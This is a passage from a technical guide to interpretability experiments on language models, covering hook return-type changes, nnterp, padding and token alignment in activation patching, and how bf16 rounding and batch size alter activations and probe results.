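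| `output[0].mean(dim=1)` | (4, 4096): average over tokens | (10): average over the 4,096 numbers |
| `output[0] @ probe` | (4, 10): a score for every token | (10): scores for the first prompt |
| `output[0].reshape(-1, 4096)` | (40, 4096): every token | (10, 4096): a quarter of the tokens |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | (4, 4096): the last token of each prompt | error: too many indices |

Only the last line crashes. It does the same as the third line when the layer returns a tuple, but its extra colon indexes a third dimension, which the new result lacks. The patching example for Llama in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper also uses three indices after `output[0]`, so it would crash on a current release too. The `reshape` line is probably the most dangerous in the table, because a script that used it to collect training data for an SAE would keep running and save vectors of the right width,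 but only from the first prompt in each batch.

This error can make an effective steering vector look weak. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on every prompt, and the researcher reports the average increase over a batch of 32. With the new return type, `output[0][:] += c * v` edits only the first prompt, so the average falls to 2/32, or about 0.06. A test on a single prompt would not reveal the error, because the first prompt is then the whole batch.

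*nnterp* reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but does not list the studies affected. The release notes, reproduced in *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, describe a clean-up of the code that handles optional outputs such as hidden states. The six items under "Breaking changes" do not include a layer's return type. The omission is understandable from Hugging Face's point of view, since the model's final output stayed the same.

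GPT-2 has since changed as well. Its layers return tuples according to NDIF's page for nnsight 0.6.2, but plain tensors according to the page for 0.8.4. The attention module inside each layer still returns a tuple, so `output[0]` is now right for that module but wrong for the layer.

### How nnterp standardises names and outputs

Clément Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer on top of nnsight. It renames the modules of each architecture to a common scheme close to Llama's, with `layers`, `self_attn`, `mlp`, `ln_final` and `lm_head`. The original names still work. Researchers can supply the mapping for an architecture that nnterp does not recognise in a `RenameConfig`.

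Renaming alone would not have helped with version 4.54, so nnterp also provides accessors for inputs and outputs:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with model.trace(prompts):
    h = model.layers_output[6].save()
    model.layers_output[8] = model.layers_output[8] + c * v
```

`layers_output[6]` is always the full hidden state, with shape (batch, positions, width). nnterp detects tuples when it loads the model and unwraps them, as NDIF's *Adding Support for Your Model* explains. The unwrapping applies only to code that uses nnterp's accessors. `model.layers[6].output` still has the type that the Hugging Face code returns, and nnsight's built-in activation cache also returns the raw outputs.

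nnterp's four loading tests, which cover output shapes, attention rows (only if the researcher has enabled access to them), interventions and layer skipping, caught the 4.54 change on the day of its release. The shape test is the one suited to this error, because `output[0]` suddenly had two dimensions instead of three. An intervention test on a single prompt would have passed, since editing the first prompt does change the output.

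Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may remain in how nnterp identifies modules or reads attention probabilities. For example, attention and the MLP both write vectors of the same width to the residual stream, and changing either affects the output, so the shape and intervention tests would still pass if a `RenameConfig` swapped the two. NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that renaming may cause different behaviour in some edge cases, and that a model may transform the attention probabilities again after the point where nnterp reads them. nnterp shows a warning if nobody has tested it with the installed versions of nnsight and Hugging Face's library, in which case it is worth running the full test suite with `python -m nnterp run_tests`. These tests cover only the library, so the experiment needs its own tests.

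### Why reading attention probabilities needs slower code

Hugging Face's models can compute attention in several ways. The eager implementation computes the scores, the probabilities and the weighted averages in separate steps and stores each intermediate result as a tensor in memory. Fused implementations, such as FlashAttention, combine these steps in one GPU program and never store the full matrix of probabilities.

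A small example shows why there is nothing to read. Suppose a position can attend to two tokens, the exponentials of their scores are 7 and 3, and their values are 2 and 4. Eager attention first divides by the sum to get the probabilities and then takes the average:

```
7/10 = 0.7,  3/10 = 0.3
0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6
```

Fused attention goes through the tokens while keeping two running totals, and divides only at the end:

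```
after token 1:  sum = 7       weighted sum = 7 × 2 = 14
after token 2:  sum = 10      weighted sum = 14 + 3 × 4 = 26
output:         26 / 10 = 2.6
```

The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 never appear. (Real implementations process tokens in blocks and rescale the totals to avoid overflow.) This saves a lot of memory on long prompts. At 8,192 tokens, the probabilities for the 32 heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take up 32 × 8192² × 2 bytes, or about 4.3 GB.

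nnterp uses Hugging Face's default implementation unless the researcher loads the model with `enable_attention_probs=True`, which switches to eager attention. Requesting a fused implementation at the same time raises an error. The two implementations round differently, so the baseline run should use eager attention as well.

The attention probabilities are a variable inside Hugging Face's attention function, not the output of a module, so an ordinary forward hook cannot replace them. nnterp uses nnsight's `.source` feature, which rewrites the function so that each operation inside it has its own hook. The hook for the probabilities depends on the exact code, so a new release that renames the variable can break it. Calling `model.attention_probabilities.print_source()` shows where the hook is.

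Editing the probabilities requires some care. nnterp's *Advanced Features* has an example that removes attention to the first token and then rescales each row to sum to 1:

```python
attn_probs[:, :, :, 0] = 0
attn_probs /= attn_probs.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
```

In a model like GPT-2, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row becomes all zeros and the second line divides 0 by 0. The result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every later position in the next layer without raising an error. Writing `attn_probs[:, :, 1:, 0] = 0` avoids this by leaving the first row unchanged.

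### When plain hooks are enough

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote the same experiment with plain hooks and with nnsight. The experiment sets three neurons in an MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", which makes the model continue with a word such as "lie". The intervention takes six lines with hooks and three with nnsight. The difference is small for a single experiment, and plain hooks add no dependency that might change.

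Plain hooks are enough when a researcher works with one architecture on a local machine and needs only the inputs and outputs of whole modules. In that case, the script should pin the version of Hugging Face's library and check the shape of each activation it reads. nnsight is more useful for reading values inside a module, or for models too large to run locally. nnterp is the better starting point for comparing several architectures, because a mistake in handling one model's module names or return types could otherwise look like a difference between the models.

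Two other libraries suit more specific needs. With pyvene, the researcher describes interventions in a configuration and the library attaches the hooks, which works well for running many variations of a standard intervention. TDHook works with any PyTorch model and stores activations in dictionaries of named tensors, which helps with systems of several networks, such as those in reinforcement learning.

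## Patching prompts of unequal length in one batch

A batch is a rectangular array, so every row must have the same number of tokens. If the prompts differ in length, the tokenizer pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. A researcher who wants to patch "token 3" then needs to know which token is in column 3.

Take two prompts for GPT-2 small, "The dog sat on the" with 5 tokens and "The small black cat sat on the" with 7:

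| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | The | small | black | cat | sat | on | the |
| Short prompt, right padding | The | dog | sat | on | the | pad | pad |
| Short prompt, left padding | pad | pad | The | dog | sat | on | the |

The same index selects different tokens of the short prompt:

| | Right padding | Left padding |
|---|---|---|
| Index −1 | pad | "the" |
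| Index 3 | "on" | "dog" |
| Last prompt token | index 4 | index 6, or −1 |

`h[:, -1]` selects the last word of both prompts under left padding, but under right padding it selects a padding token from the short one. Copying column 3 from the long prompt to the short one replaces the activation at "on" with the one from "cat" under right padding, and replaces the activation at "dog" under left padding. Left padding lines up the two animals only because three words follow the animal in both prompts.

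This code finds the last prompt token on either side, where `mask` is 1 for real tokens and 0 for filler:

```python
last = (mask * torch.arange(mask.shape[1])).argmax(dim=1)
h_last = h[torch.arange(len(h)), last]
```

### Masks and position numbers

The tokenizer returns this attention mask along with the token IDs, and the model uses it to give filler tokens no weight in attention. Hugging Face's *Glossary* calls the mask optional, but according to a reply in *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?*, most models can't generate it because they lack the padding token's ID. `model(**inputs)` passes the mask, while `model(inputs.input_ids)` leaves it out.

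The model also needs a position number for each token. TransformerLens derives these from the mask with a running total, following the convention in Hugging Face's generation code. For the short prompt under left padding:

```
mask               0   0   1   1   1   1   1
running total      0   0   1   2   3   4   5
minus 1           -1  -1   0   1   2   3   4
filler set to 1    1   1   0   1   2   3   4
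```

The position number given to filler tokens is arbitrary because the mask hides them. Hugging Face's `generate` does this calculation, but a plain forward pass numbers the columns from 0 to 6, so the first word of the short prompt gets position 2 instead of 0.

Shifting the position numbers changes every activation in GPT-2, because the model adds a different learned vector to the residual stream for each position. In wangkuiyi's *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, GPT-2 continued "Hello, my dog is cute" with a sentence about a puppy. With four filler tokens on the left and a correct mask, it repeated "hello" instead. A reply attributed this to the missing position numbers.

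Llama uses rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position number. The attention score depends only on the distance between the two positions:

```
(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)
```

Here R_m is the rotation for position m. For the query at the final "the" and the key at "dog", the correct positions are 4 and 1. Without explicit position numbers they are 6 and 3, but n − m is −3 either way, so the scores and the residual stream match up to rounding. The rotated queries and keys do change, so patching a rotated key from a padded run into an unpadded one would copy the wrong rotation.

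| What the code passes | Right padding | Left padding, learned positions | Left padding, rotary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and positions | correct | correct | correct |
| Mask only | correct | wrong | correct |
| Neither | correct | wrong | wrong |

The table covers real tokens only. Right padding causes so few problems because the padding comes after the real tokens, so they keep their correct position numbers and can't attend to it. Hugging Face recommends right padding for GPT-2 because the model uses absolute position embeddings, which are learned vectors for each position number.

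Prompts for generation, however, need left padding, because the model continues from the last column of the batch and is not trained to continue after padding tokens. In an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a model given "1, 2, 3" with right padding produced "1, 2, 33333333333".

### Defaults that move the tokens

Hugging Face's tokenizers usually pad on the right. Its text-generation pipeline now switches to left padding for models such as GPT-2 and Llama, as Hugging Face's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* describes. The two classes in TransformerLens also differ from each other:

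| Input | `HookedTransformer` | `TransformerBridge` |
|---|---|---|
| List of strings | pads on the right by default | pads on the left, computes mask and positions |
| Token tensor with left padding | computes the mask and adjusts positions, if the tokenizer is set to left | computes neither |

The entries for `HookedTransformer` follow the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*. Moving a script from the old class to the new one can cause problems with either kind of input. With strings, the short prompt's last word moves from column 4 to column 6, not counting any start-of-text token. With left-padded tensors, real tokens start attending to padding tokens in both Llama and GPT-2.

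The bridge's own methods can also pad on different sides. `to_tokens` uses the tokenizer's default side, usually the right, but the model pads on the left when it receives the same list of strings directly. A token's index in the output of `to_tokens` may therefore be wrong in the activation cache. `to_tokens` also accepts a `padding_side` argument, but the current source code never passes it to the tokenizer. The safest approach is to tokenize once, then pass the IDs, mask and positions explicitly.

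### Averages that include filler

The model computes activations for filler tokens as well, and a plain average over columns includes them. Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector from prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that lack it. The first group has 7 tokens per prompt, and the second has 5 plus two filler tokens. One entry of the activation is 2 at every real token in both groups, and 9 at filler tokens:

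```
shows the behaviour:   7 × 2 / 7              =  2
lacks the behaviour:   (5 × 2 + 2 × 9) / 7    =  4
steering vector:       2 − 4                  = −2
correct value:         2 − 2                  =  0
```

The resulting vector points from short prompts to long ones and is unrelated to the behaviour. More data would not help if the groups still differed in length.

Activations at padding tokens can also change between library versions. In *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that a small GPT-2 model gave the same outputs at real tokens in two versions of Hugging Face's library, but different outputs at masked ones. A classifier that used the outputs at both real and masked tokens gave different scores for the same text.

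### The start-of-text token

Many models expect a special token at the start of every text, and Llama's tokenizer adds it automatically. TransformerLens adds it by default, even for models trained without one. In the short prompt, this moves "dog" from index 1 to index 2, so code written for Hugging Face's GPT-2 would patch "The" instead. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, this setting is the usual cause of off-by-one position errors.

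The token can also appear twice. A chat template, which turns a conversation into a single string with markers for each speaker, often writes the start-of-text token into the string. If the researcher then tokenizes that string in the normal way, the tokenizer adds another. In Hugging Face's library, `add_special_tokens=False` prevents this. A similar error occurs when code tokenizes a prompt in pieces and joins them, which can leave a start-of-text token in the middle. This line counts the start-of-text tokens in each prompt:

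```python
((ids == tok.bos_token_id) & mask.bool()).sum(dim=1)
```

The mask matters here because GPT-2 has no padding token. Researchers usually pad with its end-of-text token, which has the same ID as its start-of-text token, and this also makes it harder to reconstruct a mask from the tokens alone. The TransformerLens module `transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils` treats only an unbroken run of padding IDs at the padded end as filler. It takes a `prepend_bos` argument because the last ID in that run may be a real start-of-text token. The bridge sets this argument from the model's default rather than from the current call, so a researcher who turns the start token off for one batch should check that the mask still hides all the filler.

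TransformerLens adds the start-of-text token to give attention heads a position to attend to when no earlier token is relevant. A head's attention weights must always sum to 1, so in that case many heads put most of their weight on the first position, called an attention sink, where the value vector contributes little. Without a start-of-text token, the first word becomes the sink, and the model tends to lose information about that word.

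In many models, the residual stream vector at the first position also has a norm many times larger than at other positions, because a few of its entries are huge. If every prompt begins with the same start-of-text token, this vector is the same for every prompt, since the first position can attend only to itself. It therefore carries no information about the prompt, but it can dominate an average over positions. If one entry is 500 at the first position and 2 everywhere else, its average is 101.6 over 5 tokens and 73.1 over 7, a difference of −28.5 that again comes only from length.

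Many pipelines exclude the first position for this reason. Dropping column 0 is wrong under left padding, where the first real token of the short prompt is in column 2. This code uses the position numbers instead, and excludes filler at the same time:

```python
keep = mask.bool() & (pos > 0)
total = h.masked_fill(~keep[:, :, None], 0).sum(dim=1)
mean = total / keep.sum(dim=1, keepdim=True)
```

`masked_fill` is safer than multiplying by the mask, because some attention code produces NaN at filler tokens, and 0 × NaN is still NaN.

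### Patching by index in a study of number comparison

Correct padding doesn't guarantee that the tokens of two prompts correspond. Sandoval (2025) ran prompts one at a time in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, so the experiment needed no padding, but the prompts still had different lengths.

Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered correctly when "Answer:" followed the question. It answered wrongly when the prompt had "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and usually in the chat format too. Sandoval copied attention patterns at layer 10 from the successful prompt into the failing ones, and reported that this corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. The prompts differed in length, so the code patched only the first n positions, where n is the length of the shorter prompt.

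Llama 3's tokenizer splits "9.11" into "9", "." and "11", and treats the space before a number as a separate token. With the start-of-text token, the plain prompt has 17 tokens, the Q&A prompt 19 and the chat prompt 24. Patching by index makes these pairs:

| Index | Plain prompt (source) | Q&A prompt | Chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start of text | start of text | start of text |
| 6 | "9" in 9.8 | ":" | "is" |
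| 8 | "8" | "9" in 9.8 | ":" |
| 11 | "9" in 9.11 | "or" | "." in 9.8 |
| 13 | "11" | "9" in 9.11 | "or" |
| 16 | final ":" | "?" with a line break | "." in 9.11 |
| After 16 | none | "A", ":" | "11", "?", chat markers |

Only the start-of-text token lines up across the prompts. The question begins two positions later in the Q&A prompt than in the plain prompt, and four later in the chat prompt. The patch also misses the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. Attention patterns are also indexed by the token being attended to, so a weight on the "9" of 9.11 in the plain prompt falls on "or" in the Q&A prompt.

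Sandoval writes that this method ensures a "clean causal intervention without introducing artifacts". That requires each token position to play the same role in both prompts, which is roughly true when they differ only after a long shared beginning. These prompts differ from the second token on. If the patch changes the answer, attention at layer 10 clearly affects the answer, but that doesn't show that the patch transferred the plain prompt's way of comparing the numbers.

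The mismatch could also explain one of the negative results more simply. When Sandoval patched whole layers, the model wrote strings such as "://://", and the paper concludes that the two formats use incompatible representations. But if the prompts had the same length and the patch covered every position, the later layers would receive exactly the input they had in the plain run and would have to produce the same answer. Nonsense from a whole-layer patch is therefore a reason to check the alignment before drawing conclusions about the representations.

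The study describes two experiments as controls, but both concern switching off neurons, not patching between prompts. One repeated a test of eight suspicious neurons on eight random ones, and the other checked that the suspicious neurons were nearly inactive on an unrelated prompt. Patching in the reverse direction made the model fail on the plain prompt, but that experiment used the same rule for pairing positions.

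The same patch failed at layers 9 and 11, and so did patching only the odd-numbered heads at layer 10, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would flip the answer. But these comparisons all used the same pairing, so they can't show how much the pairing contributed. The 1,000 trials can't show this either, because the model always picked its most likely token, so each trial should have repeated the same calculation.

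The study tried five pairs of numbers, but only two pairs produced the error in the Q&A format. The patch worked for one, 9.8 and 9.11, and failed for the other, 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval suggests that two-digit numbers are tokenized differently, but "10" is a single token in Llama 3, so both questions have the same number of tokens. The study lacks two controls, a patch that aligns the words of the question and one that shifts them by a different amount.

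### Aligning the tokens

The cleanest solution is to write prompts that line up token by token. "The dog sat on the" and "The cat sat on the" differ only at index 1, so each position in one prompt corresponds to the same position in the other. In Sandoval's case, the plain and Q&A prompts both have three tokens after the "11". Adding two tokens to the front of the plain prompt would make both 19 tokens long and line up the whole question. The researcher would have to confirm that the model still answers the longer plain prompt correctly.

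If matching prompts would be too artificial, the researcher can align by role. For the dog and cat prompts, a small table is enough:

| Role | Short prompt | Long prompt | Short prompt's column under left padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Last token | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The patch then copies subject to subject and last token to last token. When a subject has several tokens, a common choice is the last, since it is the only one of them that can attend to the whole name. The bridge's `get_token_position` returns a token's first match by default and raises an error if the token is missing. For the "9" in Sandoval's question, the first match would be the one in 9.8. Tokens can also merge at the edges, as with the question mark and line break in the Q&A prompt, so it helps to print both lists of tokens before patching.

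Role alignment leaves some tokens without a partner, and the experiment provides little information about those tokens. In GPT-2, it also moves position information because the residual stream contains the learned position vector, so copying the residual stream at "dog" from position 1 to position 3 also copies the vector for position 1. Attention patterns are even harder to align because the source has no weights for tokens that exist only in the target. Patching the output of each head instead avoids that problem.

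When the experiment only compares averages or probes across many prompts, the simplest option is to sort them by token count and batch only prompts of equal length. This removes the padding, though some batches may be small. For a large body of ordinary text, TransformerLens can join documents with end-of-text tokens and cut the result into rows of equal length. Some rows then start in the middle of a document, and a token can attend to the previous document unless a special mask prevents it.

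### Comparing a prompt alone and padded

A prompt should have the same activations whether it runs alone or in a padded batch, apart from small rounding differences between batch shapes. This code tests it on both sides, using the GPT-2 `model` and `tok` from the first hook example:

```python
tok.pad_token = tok.eos_token
short = "The dog sat on the"
long = "The small black cat sat on the"

with torch.no_grad():
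    alone = model(**tok(short, return_tensors="pt"),
                  output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    for side in ["right", "left"]:
        tok.padding_side = side
        batch = tok([short, long], padding=True, return_tensors="pt")
        mask = batch.attention_mask
        pos = (mask.cumsum(-1) - 1).masked_fill(mask == 0, 1)
        both = model(**batch, position_ids=pos,
                     output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
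        real = mask[0].bool()
        for i, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(alone, both)):
            gap = (a[0] - b[0, real]).norm(dim=-1) / a[0].norm(dim=-1)
            print(side, i, gap.max().item())
```

The code divides each difference by the activation's norm, because the first position would otherwise dominate the result. In fp32, all of these normalized differences should be tiny. Removing `position_ids=pos` should make the left-padded test fail at the embeddings, which would confirm that the test can detect an error. For Llama, removing the position IDs should make almost no difference, so the equivalent check is removing the mask.

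The researcher should then repeat the comparison with the intervention switched on, because the first comparison doesn't test the hook. Under right padding, a hook that edits index −1 edits the short prompt's last token when the prompt runs alone, but a padding token when it runs in the batch.

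## How batch size and number format change activations

The same prompt can give slightly different activations when it runs alone and when it runs in a batch, even if the batch is padded correctly. This happens because the GPU rounds results throughout the forward pass and adds numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the batch. The differences are usually negligible in fp32, but in bf16 they can exceed the effect a researcher wants to measure.

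### The three formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. One bit stores the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the mantissa bits hold the digits. Bf16 keeps the exponent of fp32 and gives up 16 mantissa bits. Fp16 has three more mantissa bits than bf16 but a much smaller range. With m mantissa bits, neighbouring values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e − m) apart:

| | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
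|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Mantissa bits | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| Largest value | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 65,504 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| Spacing from 1 to 2 | 0.00000012 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| Spacing from 16 to 32 | 0.0000019 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Spacing from 1024 to 2048 | 0.00012 | 1 | 8 |

Logits often lie between 16 and 32. In bf16, logits of 20.20 and 20.30 both round to 20.25, so the difference of 0.1 is lost. But 20.30 and 20.32 round to 20.25 and 20.375, which increases their difference from 0.02 to 0.125.

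*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which running Pythia-70M, a small open model, in bf16 raised its average loss from 4.55 to 6.68. The model's logits are near 1,000, where adjacent bf16 values are 4 or 8 apart, so rounding destroyed the ranking of the tokens. With bf16 weights but fp32 arithmetic the loss was 4.56, so almost all of the increase came from the bf16 arithmetic.

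Rounding also changes what a steering vector adds. If one entry of the residual stream is 1024, adding 0.5 in bf16 leaves it at 1024, and adding 5 turns it into 1032. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), which blends a carried-over state into a model's activations, checks for this by comparing the change in each dimension with the bf16 step at that activation's size. A researcher can also compute the vector that the model really received and compare it with `c * v`:

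```python
new = h + (c * v).to(h.dtype)
applied = new.float() - h.float()
```

### Why the order of addition matters

Because each addition rounds its result, grouping the same numbers differently can change the total. In bf16:

```
(1024 + 3) + 3  =  1024 + 3  =  1024
1024 + (3 + 3)  =  1024 + 6  =  1032
```

Every entry in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. The GPU programs that compute these sums, called kernels, mostly keep their running totals in fp32 even when the model is in bf16. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) examined the machine instructions of the main kernels and found that, in nearly all of them except attention, most of the error arises when the kernel rounds its final result to 16 bits for the next kernel.

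The order of addition still matters, because two fp32 totals that differ slightly can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 1027.9999 and 1028.0001 round to 1024 and 1032 in bf16. Most small differences disappear in rounding, but a few grow to the full gap between adjacent bf16 values.

A forward hook receives activations that have already been rounded to the number format the model runs in. Calling `.float()` on a saved activation makes later arithmetic more precise, but it can't restore the digits lost in rounding.

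### Batch invariance

A common explanation for varying outputs was that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that this does not apply to a normal forward pass. Multiplying the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-identical results every time. What changed the result was the size of the batch:

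```python
x = torch.linspace(-1000, 1000, 2048 * 4096, device="cuda").view(2048, 4096)
w = torch.linspace(-1000, 1000, 4096 * 4096, device="cuda").view(4096, 4096)
alone = x[:1] @ w
batched = (x @ w)[:1]
print((alone - batched).abs().max())
```

Mathematically, both lines compute the same row, but their results differed by as much as 1669.25. The difference is this large because the inputs are large. The running total of the products, added in order, reaches about a billion, where neighboring values are 64 apart even in fp32.

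With many rows, a kernel can give each core its own outputs to compute, with each output's whole sum done on one core. With one row, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end, which changes how the additions are grouped. A kernel is batch-invariant if an input gives bit-identical results whatever else is in its batch. In a transformer, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention need special care. Attention is the hardest because its grouping can also depend on how many of a prompt's tokens the model processes at once and how many are already in the key-value cache.

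On a shared server, the batch depends on what other users send. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. Then 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

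Batch-invariant inference is slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds in the serving engine vLLM by default, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with that version and a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% in the engine SGLang and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In vLLM, the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on batch invariance. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still calls the feature a beta but lists dozens of tested models.

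### A study of 768 probes

Developers increasingly use probes to monitor models in deployment, where batch size varies with demand and the number format may differ from the one in training. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much these differences matter.

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and messages as spam or ordinary. After each text, the model generated 20 tokens with greedy decoding. Khatri saved the residual stream after layer 3 and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth, for the last prompt token and for generated tokens 5, 10 and 20.

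The experiment used three types of probe: logistic regression, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and a small neural network with three. One probe for each combination of model, task, format, depth, position and type gives 864 probes (3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3), and discarding Gemma's fp16 runs left 768. Khatri trained every probe at batch size 4 and tested it on the same texts in all the other configurations.

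This table gives the median change in the activation at the last prompt token, as a share of the activation's length:

| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | no valid runs |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Format, from fp32 to bf16 | 1.0% | 0.85% | 0.44% |

The noise in bf16 was about eight times the noise in fp16, as expected from bf16 having three fewer mantissa bits (2³ = 8). For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more than converting the whole model from fp32 to bf16 did. The other two models show the same pattern, but their fp32 runs needed a larger GPU, so their values in the last row reflect a change of GPU as well as number format. The exact zeros in fp32 depend on the particular kernels and shapes, so other fp32 runs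 may not produce them.

The noise had no consistent direction. Activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 differed by no more than those at 4 and 8, so the rounding errors at each batch size behaved like an independent random sample. The noise also grew little with depth, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that error grew exponentially from layer to layer. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhu and colleagues measured absolute squared error, while Khatri divided the error by the norm of the activation vector, which usually grows with depth too.

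At the prompt, only 0.076% of probe verdicts changed between two configurations, about one in 1,300. During generation the rate was much higher, and almost all of the increase came from texts on which the two runs had generated different tokens:

| Probe reads | All verdicts changed | Same tokens generated | Different tokens generated | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
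| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Rounding changed the generated text by swapping the order of the two most likely tokens when they were nearly tied. In bf16, a different batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by token 20 the two runs had produced different tokens for 25%. In fp16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In fp32, changing the batch size changed no tokens and none of 201,960 probe verdicts. The probes were therefore robust to rounding itself, but in the 16-bit formats they were often applied to different text. Khatri suggests using batch-invariant generation, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe.

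### Why accuracy hid the changes

The change in a probe's accuracy can be smaller than the share of its classifications that changed, because new errors and corrected errors offset each other. Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 texts, and in a new configuration 15 classifications go from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. Then 2.8% of the classifications have changed, but accuracy has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points.

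In Khatri's data, verdicts changed in both directions almost equally. At generated token 20, 6,813 verdicts moved from one class to the other and 6,671 moved the opposite way. At the prompt, accuracy never shifted by more than 0.47 points in 1,392 tests. Overall, the share of changed verdicts was two to nine times the change in accuracy. For a monitor that decides whether to block a particular request, agreement on individual examples is a more useful measure than accuracy.

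### Overflow in fp16

Gemma-3-4B failed in fp16 for a different reason. Its activations exceed 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and become infinite. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, which spreads through the forward pass. In Khatri's runs, every logit was NaN, as was every activation saved from halfway through the model onwards. The program still produced tokens from those logits, so even the finite activations saved after layer 3 during generation were meaningless.

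Gemma ran normally in bf16, which has the same range as fp32. Running `torch.isfinite(h).all()` on saved activations catches infinities and NaNs, but checking only an early layer would have missed them at the prompt.

Overflow can also occur in the researcher's own calculations. Fp16 can hold an entry of 300 but not its square, 90,000, so `(h ** 2).sum()` returns infinity, while `(h.float() ** 2).sum()` gives the right answer. The same can happen in fp32. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) gives an example with entries of 10^20.

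### What this means for patching and steering

Khatri studied only probes, not patching, steering or SAEs. The experiments covered two fairly easy tasks, using dense models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and batches of at most 16. Each probe was trained with a single random seed, so the study did not measure how many verdicts would change from retraining alone. The comparison of individual verdicts covered only final-layer probes trained in fp32.

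Some measurements are more sensitive than others to the same activation noise. In bf16, changing the batch size altered 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt and 2.1% of the model's next tokens. A patching experiment that counts how often the top token changes is therefore more affected than one that averages logit differences. A steering experiment that counts changed completions needs an unsteered comparison, because a quarter of the texts may differ by token 20 without any steering.

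A steering vector 1% as long as the activation is about as large as the bf16 noise. It can still have a measurable average effect because it points the same way on every prompt, while the direction of the noise varies.

Rounding error especially affects small differences between activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, computed one such difference at each layer in bf16 and found a similar value across tasks. When recomputed in fp32, the difference was only 14–23% as large and its directions were nearly unrelated to the bf16 ones. Most of the apparent pattern was rounding error, which looked universal because it doesn't depend on the task. Comparisons between two conditions still held because both contained the same rounding error, which cancelled.

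Patching in activations from a run in another number format can also change the model's output. When *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) copied fp16 hidden states into a bf16 forward pass at layer 20 or earlier, the top token changed about 36% of the time. This is far above Khatri's rates, presumably because the top two tokens were nearly tied on these prompts. The gap between the top two logits was only 0.04 where the two formats had produced different text, compared with 5.73 where they had agreed.

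### A steering test that missed its tolerance

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, encountered rounding in a control experiment. They steered Qwen2.5-7B to turn verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish. To test whether the effect arose because the output is sensitive to any push of the right strength, they built a control vector nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, whose predicted effect on the output, calculated from the model's gradient, was the same.

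The vectors also had to match in length, to within a relative error of 0.00001. After conversion to bf16, the errors reached 0.000098 in Qwen and 0.000124 in Llama. The team reported the test as inconclusive, without relaxing the tolerance or repeating the experiment, and did not use it to support their main claim.

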